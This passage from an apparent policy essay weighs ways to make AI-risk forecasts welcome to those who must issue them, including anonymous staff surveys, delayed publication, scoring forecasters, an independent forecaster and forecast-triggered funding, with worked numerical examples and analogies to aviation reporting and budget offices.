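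About 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, so the promise of lighter punishment isn't the only reason people report. They also see that their reports are used. NASA passes urgent hazards to the authorities and publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter, and NASA's *ASRS* argues that this feedback encourages people to keep reporting. It also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so nobody should use them to calculate how often a hazard occurs.

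Anonymizing forecasts would work less well for AI companies, because there are so few that a detailed forecast about an unreleased model could easily identify its maker. It could work better for their staff. An outside body could ask a few hundred researchers at several companies to estimate the chance that their employer's models will cross a danger threshold within a year, and publish only the combined results. No executive would have to defend the published estimate, although the companies would have to let their staff answer.

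### Confidential forecasts with later publication

A company could also give a regulator its forecasts in confidence if the regulator promised to publish them two years later. By then, rivals would learn little from them, and outsiders could score the accuracy of any whose date had passed. The Federal Reserve similarly publishes its staff's economic forecasts after about five years. Companies that signed the EU code already give a regulator their forecasts in confidence, but the code sets no date for publishing them.

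Companies would probably prefer a two-year delay to immediate publication, and governments would get warnings that companies might not give in public. Funders would gain the least, because they would have to choose grants before seeing the forecasts.

But secrecy mainly protects a company from blame, which was the smaller of the two harms to the leader. A regulator who reads a forecast that puts the risk at 40% can still order the company to delay a product. A company that expects such an order has almost as much reason to understate the risk in private as in public.

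### Judging forecasters on many questions

If a company publishes a single forecast giving an event a 20% chance, there is a 20% chance that the event will happen and the company will look foolish. If it publishes 50 such forecasts on unrelated questions, it should expect about ten of the events to happen, and any number from about five to fifteen would be unremarkable. If the real chance were 40% each time, about 20 would happen, which is too many to explain by luck.

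Someone other than the company should choose the questions, because the company could otherwise fill the list with events it was sure about. The questions also need to be fairly independent, because underestimating the pace of progress once can produce a series of misses, as Todd's comparison of AI forecasts suggested.

The forecasting tournament for US intelligence scored people on the accuracy of their forecasts, and grant-makers at Coefficient Giving score forecasts about their own grants. AI companies with good forecasters might welcome a chance to build a public record, but none of the leading companies appears to publish one for forecasts of dangerous capabilities. A government could use such records to judge which companies' warnings to trust, provided it was willing to have its own officials scored too.

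### An independent forecaster

An independent body could make AI forecasts and take the blame for errors, as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility does for the economy. A minister could then follow the official forecast without defending it. Companies would like this arrangement less, because they would lose control over how forecasts are presented and have to share information about unreleased models. Funders have already paid outsiders to forecast, and two funders held contests for essays that challenged their own estimates.

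The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to an independent AI forecaster, but its summary gave no probabilities for its 2030 scenarios. The staff of an independent body can fear blame as much as a minister does, and may make their forecasts vague to avoid it. A law that creates such a body should therefore require it to publish probabilities, and should protect its budget and director from politicians who dislike its forecasts.

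### Forecasts that release money

A government could adapt the flood plan to AI by setting aside $100 million to protect hospitals and power grids from attacks by AI systems. It would release the first $10 million, for planning and hiring, if an independent panel estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would gain a specified hacking ability within two years. It would release the other $90 million if the estimate passed 30%. Officials would not have to argue for the money again at each stage.

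The departments that received the money would like this plan, but a finance ministry might object to reserving money for something that may not happen. AI companies would welcome it if some of the money paid for their security. Private funders could adopt it most easily, since they don't need a legislature's permission. Nobody appears to have tried it with a forecast of AI capabilities.

The people who receive the money must not make the forecast, because they would have a reason to exaggerate. The panel would also raise more false alarms than river forecasters do, so the first payments should go to measures that are useful even if the alarm is false. If the safeguards in the first section's example also stopped ordinary hackers, and that benefit alone were worth half their cost, the cut-off would fall from 10% to about 5%.

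### Forecasts that compare policies

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each policy, which addresses Sarma and colleagues' complaint about single forecasts. In a hypothetical example, a major AI-enabled attack would cause a loss of 1,000.

| Policy | Chance of an attack by the end of 2029 | Expected loss | Cost of the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 12% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
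| Required testing | 7% | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Required testing and limits on release | 5% | 50 | 80 | 130 |

A minister who saw only the 12% would know there was a problem, but the full set of forecasts also shows that testing is worthwhile and the additional limits are not. This makes a forecast more valuable to the minister, which raises V in the leader's inequality. The Congressional Budget Office does something similar when it estimates how a bill would change the US deficit.

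Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, though. Imagine that testing always halves the risk of an attack, from 20% to 10% in a dangerous year and from 2% to 1% in a quiet one, but that ministers require it only in dangerous years. A good forecaster would then give a 10% risk if ministers require testing and 2% if they don't, so testing would appear to cause attacks. Forecasters can avoid this by comparing the policies at the same level of danger. They also can't score forecasts for policies that the government doesn't adopt.

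A minister would welcome these forecasts if they supported the government's plan, and a company would welcome them if they showed that a proposed rule would achieve little. Funders could use them to compare what would happen with and without a grant. Paul Christiano's 50% estimate of the probability of an AI takeover assumed that companies would fail to take proactive steps, so a minister deciding whether to require those steps would also need an estimate that assumed companies took them.

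### Whether a harmless forecast changes anything

If a forecast can't hurt the person who made it and doesn't oblige anyone to act, everyone may welcome it and then ignore it. NASA's aviation reporting system seems open to this objection. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system does not monitor or demand corrective action. NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports it has received.

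Even so, the reports contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. The FAA imposed the rule, which NASA had no power to do, and it applied to airlines whether or not they had reported anything. Nobody can count the accidents the rule prevented, but it shows that a system can protect people who give a warning while still requiring others to act on it.

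The flood plan did this more directly, because the forecast obliged the UN's fund to pay but cost the forecasters nothing. An AI plan could be both welcome and binding in the same way if an independent panel made the forecast and money already set aside paid for the response. A confidential forecast could also be binding if it set a deadline for building a safeguard, but a company would welcome it only if the safeguard was cheap or someone else helped to pay. Scoring and conditional forecasts don't by themselves oblige anyone to act, though they could make people more willing to accept a trigger based on forecasts.

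The leader's example shows how much help a company might need. Halving the blame leaves an expected cost of 2, so the leader will publish if the expected cost of the duty is below 8. Because the forecast has a 30% chance of triggering the duty, the duty can cost the leader up to about 26.7. It currently costs 40, so the government would have to pay slightly more than a third. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying a rich company for safeguards it should buy itself. Applying the duty to every competitor could provide part of the reduction instead, because no company would lose customers to a rival that had avoided the expense.

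Neither approach would make a company welcome a forecast that could force it to stop developing AI for years. A government could help pay for secure data centres and outside testers, but probably not for all the revenue a leading company would lose. The government would have to impose such a pause by law, and the company would still have a strong reason to keep its forecasts vague.
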